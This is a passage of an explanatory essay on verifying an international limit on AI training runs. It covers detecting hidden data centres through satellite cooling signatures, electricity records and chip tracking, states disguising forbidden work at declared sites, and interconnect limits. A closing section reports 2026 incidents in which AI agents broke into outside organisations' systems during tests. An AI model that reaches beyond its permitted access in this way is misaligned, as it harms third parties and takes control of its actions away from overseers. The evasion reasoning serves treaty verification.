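Armstrong could take EPO in the evening and expect to pass a test in the morning, but a large data centre gives off heat for as long as it runs, and its owner has to get the chips and electricity from somewhere. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that an American national project on the largest scale could assemble computing power equal to about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. It would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and this project would use about 740 times that much.

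Cooling equipment is the most useful visual clue. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of equipment in satellite images and count the units and fans to estimate a site's power use, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several independent checks, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

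The clue is weaker at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer might see at sites of three sizes. The last column of the table adds how long each site would need to perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow in a training run. These times are based on an assumed 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Days to reach 10^24 operations |
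|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 289 |

A site with 1,000 chips could therefore reach the limit in a month while looking like an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

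Electricity records have the same weakness. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Even a 10-megawatt site could pass for a cryptocurrency mine, because both draw steady power day and night. The records also belong to utilities in the suspected country, and its government could withhold them.

How well instruments work therefore depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10^27 operations. A site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years for such a run, so a violator who wanted to finish much sooner would have to build a much larger site, which would be easier to detect. The higher limit also permits more powerful AI, and governments may have to lower it as AI needs less computing.

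A violator could also spread the work over several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a model together, so they would rather track chips than search for buildings. AI chips are easier to track than doping drugs. Patrick Arnold could make BALCO's steroid in secret, but one company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today.

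Tracking new chips does not find the ones that owners already have. By one rough estimate, about a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which puts an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The same analysis cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the larger end would probably be difficult to conceal. Spreading chips across more sites also adds possible witnesses, because each site needs its own electricians, guards and deliveries.

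### Forbidden work at a declared site

A government that secretly misuses a declared data centre avoids most of these risks. Inspectors already know about the building, the chips and the power supply, and the construction workers have nothing to report. The likely witnesses are the researchers who do the forbidden work, the officials who approved it and the staff who manage the computers.

Instruments would have to distinguish one use of the chips from another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption and similar outside measurements could do this reliably against a state that tries to disguise its work. Such a state would know what the testers measure, as Volkswagen did in the laboratory. Inspectors could do better if they had temporary access to the code and could learn what honest work looks like at that site.

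Another option is to make the violation harder to commit. Inspectors could arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the far larger amounts of data that groups would need to exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors would then mainly have to check the cables, which requires physical access but not seeing the owner's code.

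Harack and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Instruments would then be more useful than witnesses for checking large training runs at declared sites, but nobody has yet tested the equipment against a government determined to cheat.

### How the 2026 incidents became known

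In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents give a small sample of how misconduct by AI systems comes to light, but they are weak evidence about deliberate concealment because they were accidents and the developers were not hiding a treaty breach.

The AI platform Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face gave the first alert, although the agents were running under OpenAI's control. Anthropic found its cases through its own review, and disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity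 tests* (2026).

A newspaper report revealed an incident involving Google, and the Australian government received late notice of one involving its Medicare portal. The newspaper's source may have been an insider, so the Google case does not show that outsiders found the problem without inside help.

A secret training run would usually have no outside victim of an attack, as Hugging Face was, and its developer would not want to publish an internal review. An accident could still expose the project. If its agents broke into a foreign company's computers, the company might trace them back to a data centre that no government had declared, much as the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk first drew attention to the Soviet biological weapons programme.
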